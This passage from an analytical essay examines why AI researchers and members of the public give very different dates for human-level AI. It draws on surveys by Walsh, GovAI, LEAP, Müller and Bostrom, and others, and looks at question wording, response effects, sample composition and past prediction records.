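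The difference in definition probably explains some, but less than half, of GovAI's 35-year gap. The 2018 conference survey implies that about half the gap would disappear under a looser definition, but that survey was likely to produce early dates. The 2019 survey, which matched GovAI's definition more closely, implies a smaller reduction, possibly none.

### Identical questions about a different kind of AI

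In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked both groups identical forecasting questions in May 2024, whereas even the 2019 expert survey only resembled the public's. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, after excluding 12 other adults who failed an attention check and one who left before reaching it.

The questions were about AI with subjective experience, meaning a system that feels or perceives things from its own point of view, as a person does when in pain. This is different from human-level AI, because a machine might be able to do every job in the economy without having such experience, or the reverse. The study can't provide the missing dates for human-level AI, but it shows how far apart the two groups are when the wording is the same.

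| Median estimate of the chance that such AI exists | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

At ten years, the public's estimate was only 5 points above the researchers'. GovAI's public and the 2019 researchers differed by 49 points at about ten years. When respondents named years instead of probabilities, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts.

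The public gave the higher estimates for the early dates and the lower one for 2100. The public's greater doubt that such AI will ever exist largely accounts for this. One can see roughly what each group expects if it does come to exist, by dividing the chance for a given year by the chance that it ever happens:

$$P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{ever}) = \frac{P(\text{by year } t)}{1 - P(\text{never})}$$

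For 2034, this gives 28% for the researchers (25% divided by 90%) and 40% for the public (30% divided by 75%). For 2100, it gives 78% and 80%. So if AI does gain subjective experience, the public expects it sooner than the researchers do, but the two groups nearly agree about 2100. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

Two groups can disagree in this way even if both say 2050, because one may be much more open both to a very early arrival and to no arrival at all. Neither the 2016 survey nor GovAI's asked respondents for the chance that human-level AI would never exist, so their results don't show whether the public and the experts differed over it in the same way.

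Identical wording does not always remove the gap. In both Walsh's survey and LEAP, experts and lay people answered the same questions and still disagreed. Lay people expected faster progress than experts in Walsh's survey and slower progress on most of LEAP's questions. Something other than the wording must explain these differences. The surveys asked about different things, in different years, and recruited their lay respondents in different ways.

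The subject probably matters a good deal when the question is about subjective experience. AI researchers know a lot about what machines can do, but that knowledge doesn't tell them which machines would feel anything. Dreksler and colleagues suggest also surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists, who have theories of consciousness that technical researchers may lack. It is unsurprising that experts' forecasts resemble the public's on a question where they have little relevant expertise. Also, by May 2024 ChatGPT had been available to both groups for a year and a half, and experts' dates for human-level AI had become earlier since GovAI's survey.

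People can also interpret the same definition differently. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public was more inclined than researchers to think that certain abilities require subjective experience. Someone who believes a machine must have feelings to comfort a patient will interpret "almost all tasks" more strictly than a researcher who thinks the right behaviour is enough. But this difference would lead the public to predict human-level AI later, so it can't explain why Walsh's readers and GovAI's respondents predicted it so early.

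## How the form of the question changes the dates

Walsh asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability of arriving, while GovAI asked how likely it was to arrive by a given year. AI researchers give noticeably later dates when asked GovAI's kind of question, so part of the gap between experts and the public might come from the form of the question rather than from different beliefs.

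### What happened when researchers got one form or the other

The 2016 and 2023 expert surveys randomly assigned respondents to one of the two forms, so a consistent difference between the halves should come from the form itself. In the 2016 results that AI Impacts published, the halves can be compared directly wherever the median date from one half matches a year offered to the other. If the median researcher in the first half puts a 50% chance 40 years away, the second half's median chance of arrival within 40 years should be 50%.

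| What machines can replace | Within | Chance implied by the dates | Chance given directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck drivers | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salespeople | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeons | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| People at every task (HLMI) | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI researchers | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| People in every occupation | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

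The two halves agreed about truck drivers in ten years' time. In every other comparison, the people who gave probabilities were more cautious. The differences were largest for surgeons and AI researchers, at 40 percentage points each.

In their paper on that survey, Grace and colleagues estimated the size of the effect for HLMI with a regression that controlled for region, seniority, citations and gender. The coefficient for the fixed-probability form was −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years to a 50% chance. Since $e^{-0.34}$ is about 0.71, researchers who named dates expected a wait about 29% shorter than those who named probabilities. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044), and the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a wait half as long.

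The 2023 survey was much larger, and in it the wait did double. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who named dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers, before any curve-fitting, and they show the same ratio. Among respondents who named dates, the median was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among those who named probabilities, the median chance was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

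That is a big effect for a change that shouldn't matter, but it is smaller than the disagreement among the researchers. Among those who named dates in 2023, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years.

It isn't clear why people answer this way. Respondents to a fixed-probability question name the year when the chance of human-level AI reaches 90%, which more or less assumes that it will arrive, whereas those who doubt it can answer 0% for all three years in a fixed-year question. This may partly explain the difference, but the surveys did not test it.

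Grace and colleagues found earlier forecasting research that documented a difference between the two forms of the question, but no clear guidance on which was more accurate, so they pooled the answers. *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* describes the same choice in research on how long people expect to live. Researchers can ask for an expected age at death, which is simple but doesn't show how unsure the person is, or for the chance of reaching a given age.

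### Walsh's gap and GovAI's gap

Walsh gave experts and readers the same form of question, so the form alone can't explain the 22-year gap between them, though it may have made the gap smaller. In 2017 the median reader expected to wait 22 years for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the median AI expert expected to wait 44. If a fixed-year question had made both waits 1.4 times as long, they would have been 31 and 62 years. If it had doubled them, as happened in 2023, they would have been 44 and 88 years. The experts' wait would still be twice the readers', but the gap would have grown to 31 or 44 years.

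GovAI's comparison was less even because the public answered only the fixed-year form, which tends to produce late dates, while the date for the 2016 researchers combined both forms. The public's date was still 35 years earlier. A fairer comparison would use only the researchers who also answered the fixed-year form. Their median chance of HLMI was 1% within ten years and 10% within twenty, compared with 54% and 70% for the public.

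Estimating a date for that half of the researchers takes some guesswork. In 2023 the pooled wait of 24 years was about the geometric mean of the shorter and longer waits, 17 and 34 years. If the same was true in 2016, and the fixed-year wait was 1.4 times the fixed-probability wait, the pooled 45 years would split into about 38 and 53. The researchers who named probabilities would then have reached a 50% chance in about 2069, 43 years after the public's date instead of 35.

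The form of the question also makes the two lay groups look more alike than they were. Walsh's readers had the later forecast, a median of 2039, even though they named dates, which should have made it earlier. GovAI's respondents named probabilities, which should have made their forecast later, but it was 2026.

All this assumes that lay people react to the two forms as researchers do. The only test came before the 2016 survey, when its organisers tried their questions on Mechanical Turk workers. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that these workers, like the experts, consistently gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities. It describes the evidence as modest and gives no figures for the workers, so there is some evidence for the direction of the effect in lay people but none for its size. The effect could well be small among the public GovAI surveyed, because much of that public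 thought human-level AI was close, and researchers gave the same answer in both forms about truck drivers in ten years, an event they thought was close.

The form of a question can also change lay answers far more than it changed researchers' answers here. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and estimates from different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. Dates for human-level AI don't involve such tiny numbers, so an effect that large is unlikely, but we shouldn't assume that the public's answers are as stable as the experts'.

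LEAP has asked experts and the public both forms of the question, and experts expected faster progress than the public on each. They gave an earlier year for eight-hour software tasks and a higher probability that AI would be at least a "technology of the century" by 2040.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Asking for probabilities has another drawback, which psychologists noticed in health surveys. Some people gave a 50% chance to quite unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced these answers to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use to mean that they have no idea. The excess 50% answers appeared when respondents could write any number and disappeared when they had a scale with explicit options.

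Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, checked this by asking 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then say whether each answer was a good estimate or meant they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know, and people with little education or weak number skills were more likely to answer 50%. The estimates of people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they carried less information.

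A 50% that means "I don't know" is far too high as an estimate of someone's risk of cancer. Its effect on forecasts of human-level AI depends on the dates in the question. Suppose Dan, who has never thought about the subject, is asked GovAI's question. He says 50% for the next ten years, meaning that he doesn't know. He still has no idea when asked about twenty and fifty years, but more time must make it more likely, so he says 70% and then something near 90%. His answers are then recorded as a forecast that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

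Suppose the first date had been 40 years away. Dan would have said 50% to that, and he would have gone into the data as someone who expected human-level AI in 2058. He knows exactly as much as before, and his forecast has moved by 30 years. With Walsh's question he couldn't have said "fifty-fifty" at all, because he had to pick a year. (He might have picked one from the middle of the list, but the middle of Walsh's eight options lies between 2050 and 2075, later than the date most readers chose.)

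Dan's answers are uncomfortably close to those of GovAI's median respondent, who chose the 40–60% band for ten years, 60–80% for twenty and 80–95% for fifty. Researchers are presumably less prone to answering like Dan because they are used to probabilities. So even if both groups were asked the same question, with ten years as its first date, the public could seem to expect human-level AI sooner than the experts do simply because more of the public had no opinion.

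The Center for the Governance of AI offered explicit ranges and an "I don't know" option, which gave some protection against people answering "fifty-fifty" when they didn't know. But the label on the middle range, "equally likely as unlikely", means nearly the same as "fifty-fifty".

The spread of the answers gives a better idea of how many Dans there were. The three central bands each cover 20 percentage points, so if the middle one had attracted a crowd of people with no view, it should stand well above its neighbours. For ten years, 399 people chose the middle band, 295 the one below and 425 the one above. The average of the neighbours is 360, so the surplus is about 39 people, or 2% of those who answered. The same survey's question about widespread harm from AI shows a clearer bump. There the middle band had 115 people and its neighbours averaged 77, a surplus of 7%. (This is only a rough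 check, because honest opinions can cluster in the middle too.)

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, considered how to redistribute surplus 50s. A cruder approach is to discard every middle answer, including the sincere ones. In the GovAI survey, this makes the public look even more confident. The mean chance of human-level AI within ten years rises from 54% to 56%, and the median moves up a band, to 60–80%, because 795 people put the chance above 60% and only 549 put it below 40%. Random guesses wouldn't produce that lean either.

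The answers for later dates also count against the problem, but only weakly. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* found in Indian data that uncertainty, as shown by answers of 50%, grew with the length of the period people had to judge. In GovAI's survey, middle answers instead fell from 399 for ten years to 328 for twenty and 198 for fifty, while "I don't know" answers rose from 255 to 311. But Dan's case would also explain the fall in middle answers, since he moves up the scale after his first shrug.

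In the Indian study, about a quarter of respondents gave themselves a better chance of surviving a longer period than a shorter one, which is impossible. This is a reason for caution when reading GovAI's answers one date at a time. GovAI's published totals show only that at least 17 people made a comparable mistake or skipped the shorter period. But totals hide most such errors, because upward and downward errors cancel out.

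The habit of answering "fifty-fifty" can make the public seem to expect AI later than experts do, rather than earlier, if the question asks about a distant enough date. In the 2024 survey about AI with subjective experience, the public's median was closer to 50% than the researchers' for both 2034 (30% against 25%) and 2100 (60% against 70%). Some people answering "fifty-fifty" would produce that pattern, but so would the public's greater doubt that such AI will ever exist, and we can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

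### Dates that assume the event will happen

LEAP's date for AGI is conditional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and gave 2050 as the year if they did. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no such majority forms this century, so it does not mean that the median expert saw an even chance of AGI by 2050.

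To get the overall chance for a year $t$, one multiplies the two answers:

$$P(\text{by } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so a straight line between the two reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The same calculation puts the superforecasters' forecast at a 40% chance by 2047.

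How much the conversion changes the date depends on how likely a person thinks AGI is to arrive this century. Someone who is certain that it will can keep 2050 as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. For someone who gives it 60%, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 83%, which on the experts' figures happens after 2065. Someone who gives it less than 50% has no such date before 2100, however early their conditional date is.

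The 2057 figure also depends on combining the group's medians as if they were one person's forecast. But the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 54%, 16% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. Pairing the same answers differently can lower that median to 30%, so the group's actual median can only be calculated from the individual answers.

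GovAI's respondents gave overall chances, not conditional ones, so their 2026 is more comparable with the experts' converted date of 2057. In this comparison, the conversion widens the gap between the experts and the public by about seven years. The American medians from the AIMS survey leave out everyone who answered "never", which makes them conditional, so the experts' unconverted date of 2050 is a fairer match for them than 2057.

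### How many years these effects could explain

These effects do not help to explain the 22-year gap between experts and the public in Walsh's survey. Both groups gave dates and had no option to answer "fifty-fifty". They could also answer "never", so the medians were not conditional on human-level AI arriving.

GovAI's 35 years are more vulnerable, because the data may include people like Dan. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme case, that all 399 people who chose the middle band for ten years had no idea. Suppose also that they all originally answered above 60% for twenty years, but on reflection would have put the chance below 5% for both periods. Moving them down would shift the public's median from the 40–60% band to 20–40% for ten years, and from 60–80% to 40–60% for twenty years. The public would then put an even chance at about 2038 instead of 2028.

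So "fifty-fifty" answers could account for at most ten years of the gap, and probably far less, because the surplus in the middle band is small. The form of the question has the opposite effect. If the researchers who named probabilities would have said 2069, their date was still about 31 years later than the public's, even after this extreme correction. The public's easier definition may account for some more years. But even after the correction, the median member of the public gave human-level AI a 20–40% chance within ten years, while the median researcher asked the same form of question gave it 1%.

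## Who was asked, and what they knew about AI

Differences in definition and question form explain only part of the gap between the public GovAI surveyed and AI researchers, and none of the gap in Walsh's survey. Much of the rest presumably comes from who answered. The surveys reached very different lay people, and one group of experts gave almost the same date as the readers Walsh surveyed. These findings complicate the usual explanation that lay people expect human-level AI early because they know little about AI.

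### Three kinds of public

| | Walsh, 2017 | GovAI, 2018 | LEAP, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay respondents | 548 | 2,000 | About 1,400 |
| Where they came from | A link at the end of an article about AI | An online polling panel | Earlier research projects, some lasting weeks |
| Country | Several, mainly Australia and the US | US | US |
| Weighted to match the population | No | Yes | Yes |

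Walsh's readers were probably the best educated of the three groups. Walsh reports that 85% of The Conversation's readers have at least an undergraduate degree, 59% are under 44, and 40% earn $100,000 or more. But these figures are for the website's whole readership. None of the survey's eight questions covered education or age, so the people who followed the link may have been more or less educated than other readers.

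GovAI's sample was a cross-section of Americans, including many who never went beyond high school. Both groups still gave much earlier dates than AI researchers did, so a lack of general education can't be the main reason why.

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues first invited about 2,600 people who had taken part in demanding studies on an online research platform. They then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because the first round had reached too few of them. Weighting made the group resemble the United States in age, gender, race, income, education and party, but it can't correct for other differences between people who volunteer for weeks of forecasting and people who don't.

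The weights also apply only to LEAP's medians and averages. Murphy and colleagues did not use them in the significance tests, so the finding that the public expected significantly less progress in 71% of forecasts describes the unweighted sample of volunteers.

LEAP's public probably gave each answer more thought than GovAI's respondents did. The median member of LEAP's public spent 29 minutes on five or six questions, or about five minutes on each. GovAI reports that its median respondent finished the whole survey in 13 minutes, including questions about global risks, an arms race with China and trust in technology companies, so few can have spent even one minute on the date of human-level AI.

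### Experts who agreed with Walsh's readers

Walsh's readers gave a date of 2039, one year before the 2040 median from the earlier expert survey whose question Walsh had reused. Walsh's own AI experts gave 2061. The two groups of experts therefore differed by 21 years, nearly as much as the 22 years between Walsh's experts and the readers.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they contacted four groups for that earlier survey in 2012 and 2013:

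| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
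| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The first group belonged to a small movement that wanted AI research to turn from specialised programs back to general intelligence. Walsh suspected that such people were predisposed to expect human-level AI early, and they differed from mainstream researchers in other ways. When Müller and Bostrom asked which lines of research might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of this group chose whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain in software, while none of the most cited authors did. The group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of human-level AI, compared with 50% among the most cited authors.

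About 65% of this group replied, compared with 22% of everyone else. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted its conferences and announced the survey there. If its members had replied at the same rate as the others, about 25 of them would have taken part and made up 20% of the sample instead of 42%. The overall median would then probably have been close to 2050, the date given by both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors.

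That would remove up to half of the 21-year difference with Walsh's experts. The remaining 11 years are hard to interpret because only 29 of the most cited authors replied, and the median for Walsh's experts fell in the 25-year gap between the answer options 2050 and 2075.

Walsh's readers and Müller and Bostrom's experts agreed less closely than their dates for a 50% chance, 2039 and 2040, suggest. The experts took their survey four or five years earlier, so they expected to wait about 27 years and the readers 22. The experts gave an earlier date for a 10% chance (2022 against 2026) and a later one for a 90% chance (2075 against 2060). The 2075 date would be even later if Müller and Bostrom had not dropped the 28 people who answered "never" at that level. Still, a researcher comparing these two groups would have found no important gap at 50%, and might have concluded that the public was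 well informed.

Müller and Bostrom also describe earlier polls in which the choice of experts seems to have mattered even more. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, the audience was asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2045 for an even chance that AI could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The contrast is important even though the questions differed.

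Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys on the subject up to 2022 and noted that forecasts had become later since 2016. Before 2016, most group forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050; after that, most fell between 2040 and 2070. This shift may be partly due to a change in who was surveyed. Several early surveys polled attendees at small conferences, some devoted to general intelligence, while the large surveys from 2016 onwards contacted hundreds of authors from the main AI conferences.

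Only 76 of LEAP's 339 experts are computer scientists. Another 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists, and 119 work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. An economist may know a lot about how firms adopt technology but little about how to train a model. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions, so this mix should not make LEAP much harder to compare with older surveys.

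Effective altruism is a closer parallel to the general-intelligence conferences. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its members have long been interested in advanced AI. Murphy and colleagues classed 28% of their expert respondents as affiliated with it, counting anyone who works on AI safety, compared with 14% of the group they wanted to represent. To correct for this, they gave affiliated experts less weight, which cut their share to 12% and hardly changed the results.

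If every affiliated expert had forecast faster progress than every other expert, the unweighted median would have been at the 69th percentile of the others' forecasts (50/72), and weighting would have lowered it to the 57th (50/88). A shift that large should have been visible, given how much LEAP's questions divide the experts. The over-representation of this movement therefore doesn't seem to explain why LEAP's experts expect faster progress than the public.

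### What a technical education changes

Baobao Zhang, who led GovAI's survey, said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that she was surprised by how early the public expected human-level AI. She suggested that people might not understand what goes into AI research and development, or might have a different idea of what AI is than experts do.

If people expect human-level AI early because they don't know the research, those with technical training should give later dates. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sample included 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering. The table compares their average answers, as published by GovAI, with those of the other respondents and of the machine-learning researchers who answered a very similar question in 2019.

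| Chance of human-level AI | No such degree | Computer science or engineering degree | Researchers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years ahead | 55% | 48% | 5% |
| About 20 years ahead | 71% | 67% | 18% |
| About 50 years ahead | 81% | 69% | 63% |

People with technical degrees were more cautious than people without them at every date. At ten years, the two groups differed by 7 points, which is probably not due to chance, because the spread of the answers implies a margin of error of about 4 points. But the difference between people without technical degrees and the researchers was much larger, at 50 points. At 20 years, the corresponding differences were 4 and 53 points.

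A straight line between the degree holders' averages of 48% for 2028 and 67% for 2038 puts their 50% date at about 2029. That is three years after the public's 2026 and three decades before the researchers' 2060.

The 50-year forecasts look different. Here people with technical degrees were 12 points below everyone else and only 6 above the researchers. A quarter of them put the chance of human-level AI by 2068 at 50% or less, while the corresponding figure for the others was 70%. A technical education seems to make people less sure that human-level AI will arrive within their lifetimes, without making them much less inclined to think it could arrive soon. (The researchers' figures come from a single fitted curve and the public's from averages, so a few points either way mean little.)

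This is a weak test of Zhang's explanation, because someone with a technical degree, such as a civil engineer who graduated in 1985, may know nothing about machine learning. Better measures of knowledge could show a larger effect. Still, the result is evidence against the simpler idea that familiarity with computers is enough to make people forecast like AI researchers.

Murphy and colleagues worried that the public's forecasts in LEAP might be lower because some members were careless or misunderstood the questions, so they compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress, so carelessness is unlikely to explain LEAP's result. But everyone in the comparison had already shown they were willing to do demanding surveys, which makes it weaker evidence about the people who rushed through GovAI's survey.

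Experts have more knowledge of AI than practice at predicting it. Sarma and colleagues think the most important limitation of expert surveys is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. In Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey about AI with subjective experience, AI researchers were no more confident in their forecasts than the public. On a scale from 0 to 100%, median confidence was 51% for researchers and 52% for the public.

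### What people picture when they hear "AI"

An experiment in GovAI's survey gives some support to Zhang's other explanation, that the public has a different idea of AI. Each respondent saw one term chosen at random from AI, automation, machine learning and robotics, then ticked which of ten technologies used it. The list included virtual assistants, Google Search, film recommendations, driverless cars and industrial robots.

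For each technology, GovAI tested whether the share of people who ticked it differed between the four terms by more than chance would explain. Because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, it accepted a result only if the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below 0.5%, rather than the usual 5%. Nine of the ten technologies met this threshold. The exception was social robots, which people ticked about equally often under every term. Most Americans evidently don't use "AI" loosely to mean anything clever a machine does.

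Some people missed obvious answers, such as industrial robots under "robotics", and GovAI traced this partly to inattention. For people who saw the term "AI", its regression predicts the number of technologies ticked from the minutes $T$ they spent on the survey:

$$N = 3.58 + 0.14\,T - 0.14\,|T-13|$$

Among people who finished in less than the median time of 13 minutes, each extra minute was associated with 0.28 more technologies ticked as AI. Beyond 13 minutes, extra time made no difference. Someone who finished in 5 minutes ticked about 3.2 technologies, while someone who took 13 minutes or longer ticked about 5.4, which is still only about half of the list.

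This could push a forecast either way. A person who doesn't realise that Google Search uses AI may underestimate how much AI can already do, and so expect human-level AI late. Or they may think "AI" means only talking robots, believe the field has nearly succeeded, and so expect it soon. GovAI's question about human-level AI also described what machines would be able to do, rather than relying on the word "AI". Since the data are public, other researchers could check whether people who ticked few technologies gave earlier dates.

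The 2023 AIMS survey offers a clearer sign that the word "AI" itself raises expectations. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports how capable of analytical thinking Americans considered current machines, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 67 for "robots/AIs" in general and 58 for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The scores for being rational were 54 and 48. People may have rated "robots/AIs" higher because the definition they were given also mentioned virtual copies of human brains and machines that might exist in the future. The two sets of scores come from separate samples a few months apart, but both samples were nationally representative.

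Respondents to the same survey may also have given early dates for AGI because their idea of it was just as vague. Someone who imagines a generally clever computer, rather than one that could replace a nurse or an accountant, can easily believe it is only a few years away.

A different idea of AI could also lead people to expect human-level AI later. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge.

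### News about AI

Ariel Conn, who interviewed Zhang, suggested that recent advances might have influenced how fast people thought AI was progressing. Zhang said this made sense, but the evidence she cited was about jobs. In American surveys going back to the 1980s, the share of people who think automation creates more jobs than it eliminates has fallen. She thought news about AI might be responsible, but said it would take much more data to be sure.

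Walsh's readers had just seen news about AI in the article that led them to the survey, but they had chosen to read it. People who already think AI is moving fast may seek out such articles, so even a strong link between reading about AI and predicting early dates would not show that the reading caused the predictions. The AIMS researchers recorded how often people read or watched material about AI and how often they used it, so their data are useful for checking whether such a link exists.

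More recent polls show that public opinion doesn't simply follow every advance in AI. According to *AI versus mathematics*, in the online magazine Plus Maths, AI became able to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics around the middle of May 2026. In July, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reported a poll of 1,110 American citizens, of whom 33% thought AI was better than people at questions that require complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse. If news coverage gave people an exaggerated idea of AI, the result would probably be more lopsided after two months of such news.

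*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that in September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Ten weeks later, on 21 November, YouGov asked in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The future tense doesn't show what respondents believed, but it suggests that YouGov, a polling company, thought the matter was still open for most people.

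The July poll also found that Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to rate it above people at recalling facts, at complex reasoning and at creative work. This suggests that familiarity does not always make people more cautious, though some of the difference may arise because people who think highly of AI have more reason to use it. A high opinion of today's AI is also not a forecast, though it probably influences one.

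### Why the public would expect slower progress in LEAP

The public gave early dates in 2017 and 2018, but in LEAP the public expected slower progress than experts on most questions. Any explanation for the early dates has to account for LEAP's result too. If not knowing the research simply made people expect too much, LEAP's public should have given higher forecasts than the experts. Exposure to news can't simply have that effect either, because Americans had heard far more about AI by 2025 than in 2018.

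In the autumn of 2025, during LEAP's first waves, the Future of Life Institute found that 49% of an ordinary online sample expected AI to match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks within two years. The difference is therefore more likely to come from LEAP's volunteers or its questions than from the public becoming more sceptical in the meantime.

The superforecasters have far more forecasting practice than the volunteers, yet they usually sided with the experts. This counts against the possibility that weeks of making forecasts made the volunteers cautious by teaching them that most things change slowly. LEAP's comparison of accurate and inaccurate members of the public also doesn't suggest that skill lowers forecasts.

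The questions offer a more promising explanation. People who know little about a subject may rely more on whatever hint the question gives them. Suppose a person's own knowledge points to the answer $s$, the question hints at $c$, and the person gives weight $w$ to the former. The forecast is then

$$f = w\,s + (1-w)\,c$$

Take an expert with a weight of 0.8 and a lay person with a weight of 0.5, who would both say, if left to themselves, that driverless cars will provide 25% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. LEAP told respondents that the current share was 0.27%. The expert's forecast falls to 20% and the lay person's to about 13%, close to the real medians of 20% and 12%. (These weights are invented to show the mechanism, so the match is no evidence for it.)

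Now suppose the expert and the lay person both privately see a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and that a scale running from "very unlikely" to "very likely" pulls their answers toward its midpoint, 50%. With the same weights as before, the expert says 18% and the lay person 30%. The lay person now appears to expect faster progress than the expert, even though their beliefs are the same.

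This would explain both results without assuming that the public is hopeful about some things and doubtful about others. It also fits LEAP's questions about mathematics and software, which gave respondents a current figure to start from. But it doesn't explain three other results. A midpoint of 50% can't pull people above 50%, yet 46% of the GovAI respondents who answered put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above 60%. Walsh's readers chose earlier dates than the middle of the list they saw. LEAP's public also gave a lower chance than the experts did that AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", even though that question included no current figure.

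Zhang's suggestion that the public has a different idea of AI may explain some of these cases. Many people seem to regard a machine as intelligent without expecting it to transform the economy. In YouGov's July poll, 58% thought AI was already at least as good at thinking as the average person, but the median member of the public in LEAP expected it to assist with only 10% of American work hours in 2030. If people judge human-level AI by how clever it is, they will give early dates for it and still expect AI to have small effects.

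The weakness of this account is that GovAI defined human-level AI by economically relevant work, not by cleverness. For this account to hold, respondents must have ignored the definition and answered from a general impression. That is plausible for people who finished the whole survey in 13 minutes, but less plausible for LEAP's volunteers, who read longer questions and took more time. Asking those volunteers GovAI's question, and asking an ordinary sample LEAP's questions with and without the current figures, would show how much the answers depend on the people and how much on the questions.

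## Which group has been closer to the truth so far

By December 2026 no machine had met any of these surveys' definitions of human-level AI, so nobody can say yet whose date was best. Three views of the forecasts are defensible. Walsh trusted the experts because they know the obstacles. A second view is that the experts' dates are too late, since AI has advanced faster than most of them expected, and that the public's early dates now look better. A third is that neither group has shown any skill at this question. There is some evidence for each view, although much of it comes from forecasts of smaller events.

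### Predictions published since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of old predictions, is the best-known criticism of both groups. It begins with research on when experts' judgement deserves trust. People tend to judge well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. A researcher who predicts that human-level AI will arrive in 2061 has none of these advantages.

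Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished steady work, whose length people can estimate fairly well, from new ideas, which nobody can schedule. Many predictors reasoned that human-level AI would arrive once computers reached some level of power, but they didn't show that it could be built without new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala therefore expected experts to predict poorly.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared expert and non-expert forecasts using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the person had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 33 they classed as non-expert, 13 (39%) did the same. Fifteen predictions that had already failed had put it a similar number of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala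 concluded that the experts' predictions added nothing to those of non-experts.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so any collection of failures will consist mostly of predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon. A 1970 prediction that it was a century away could not be included.

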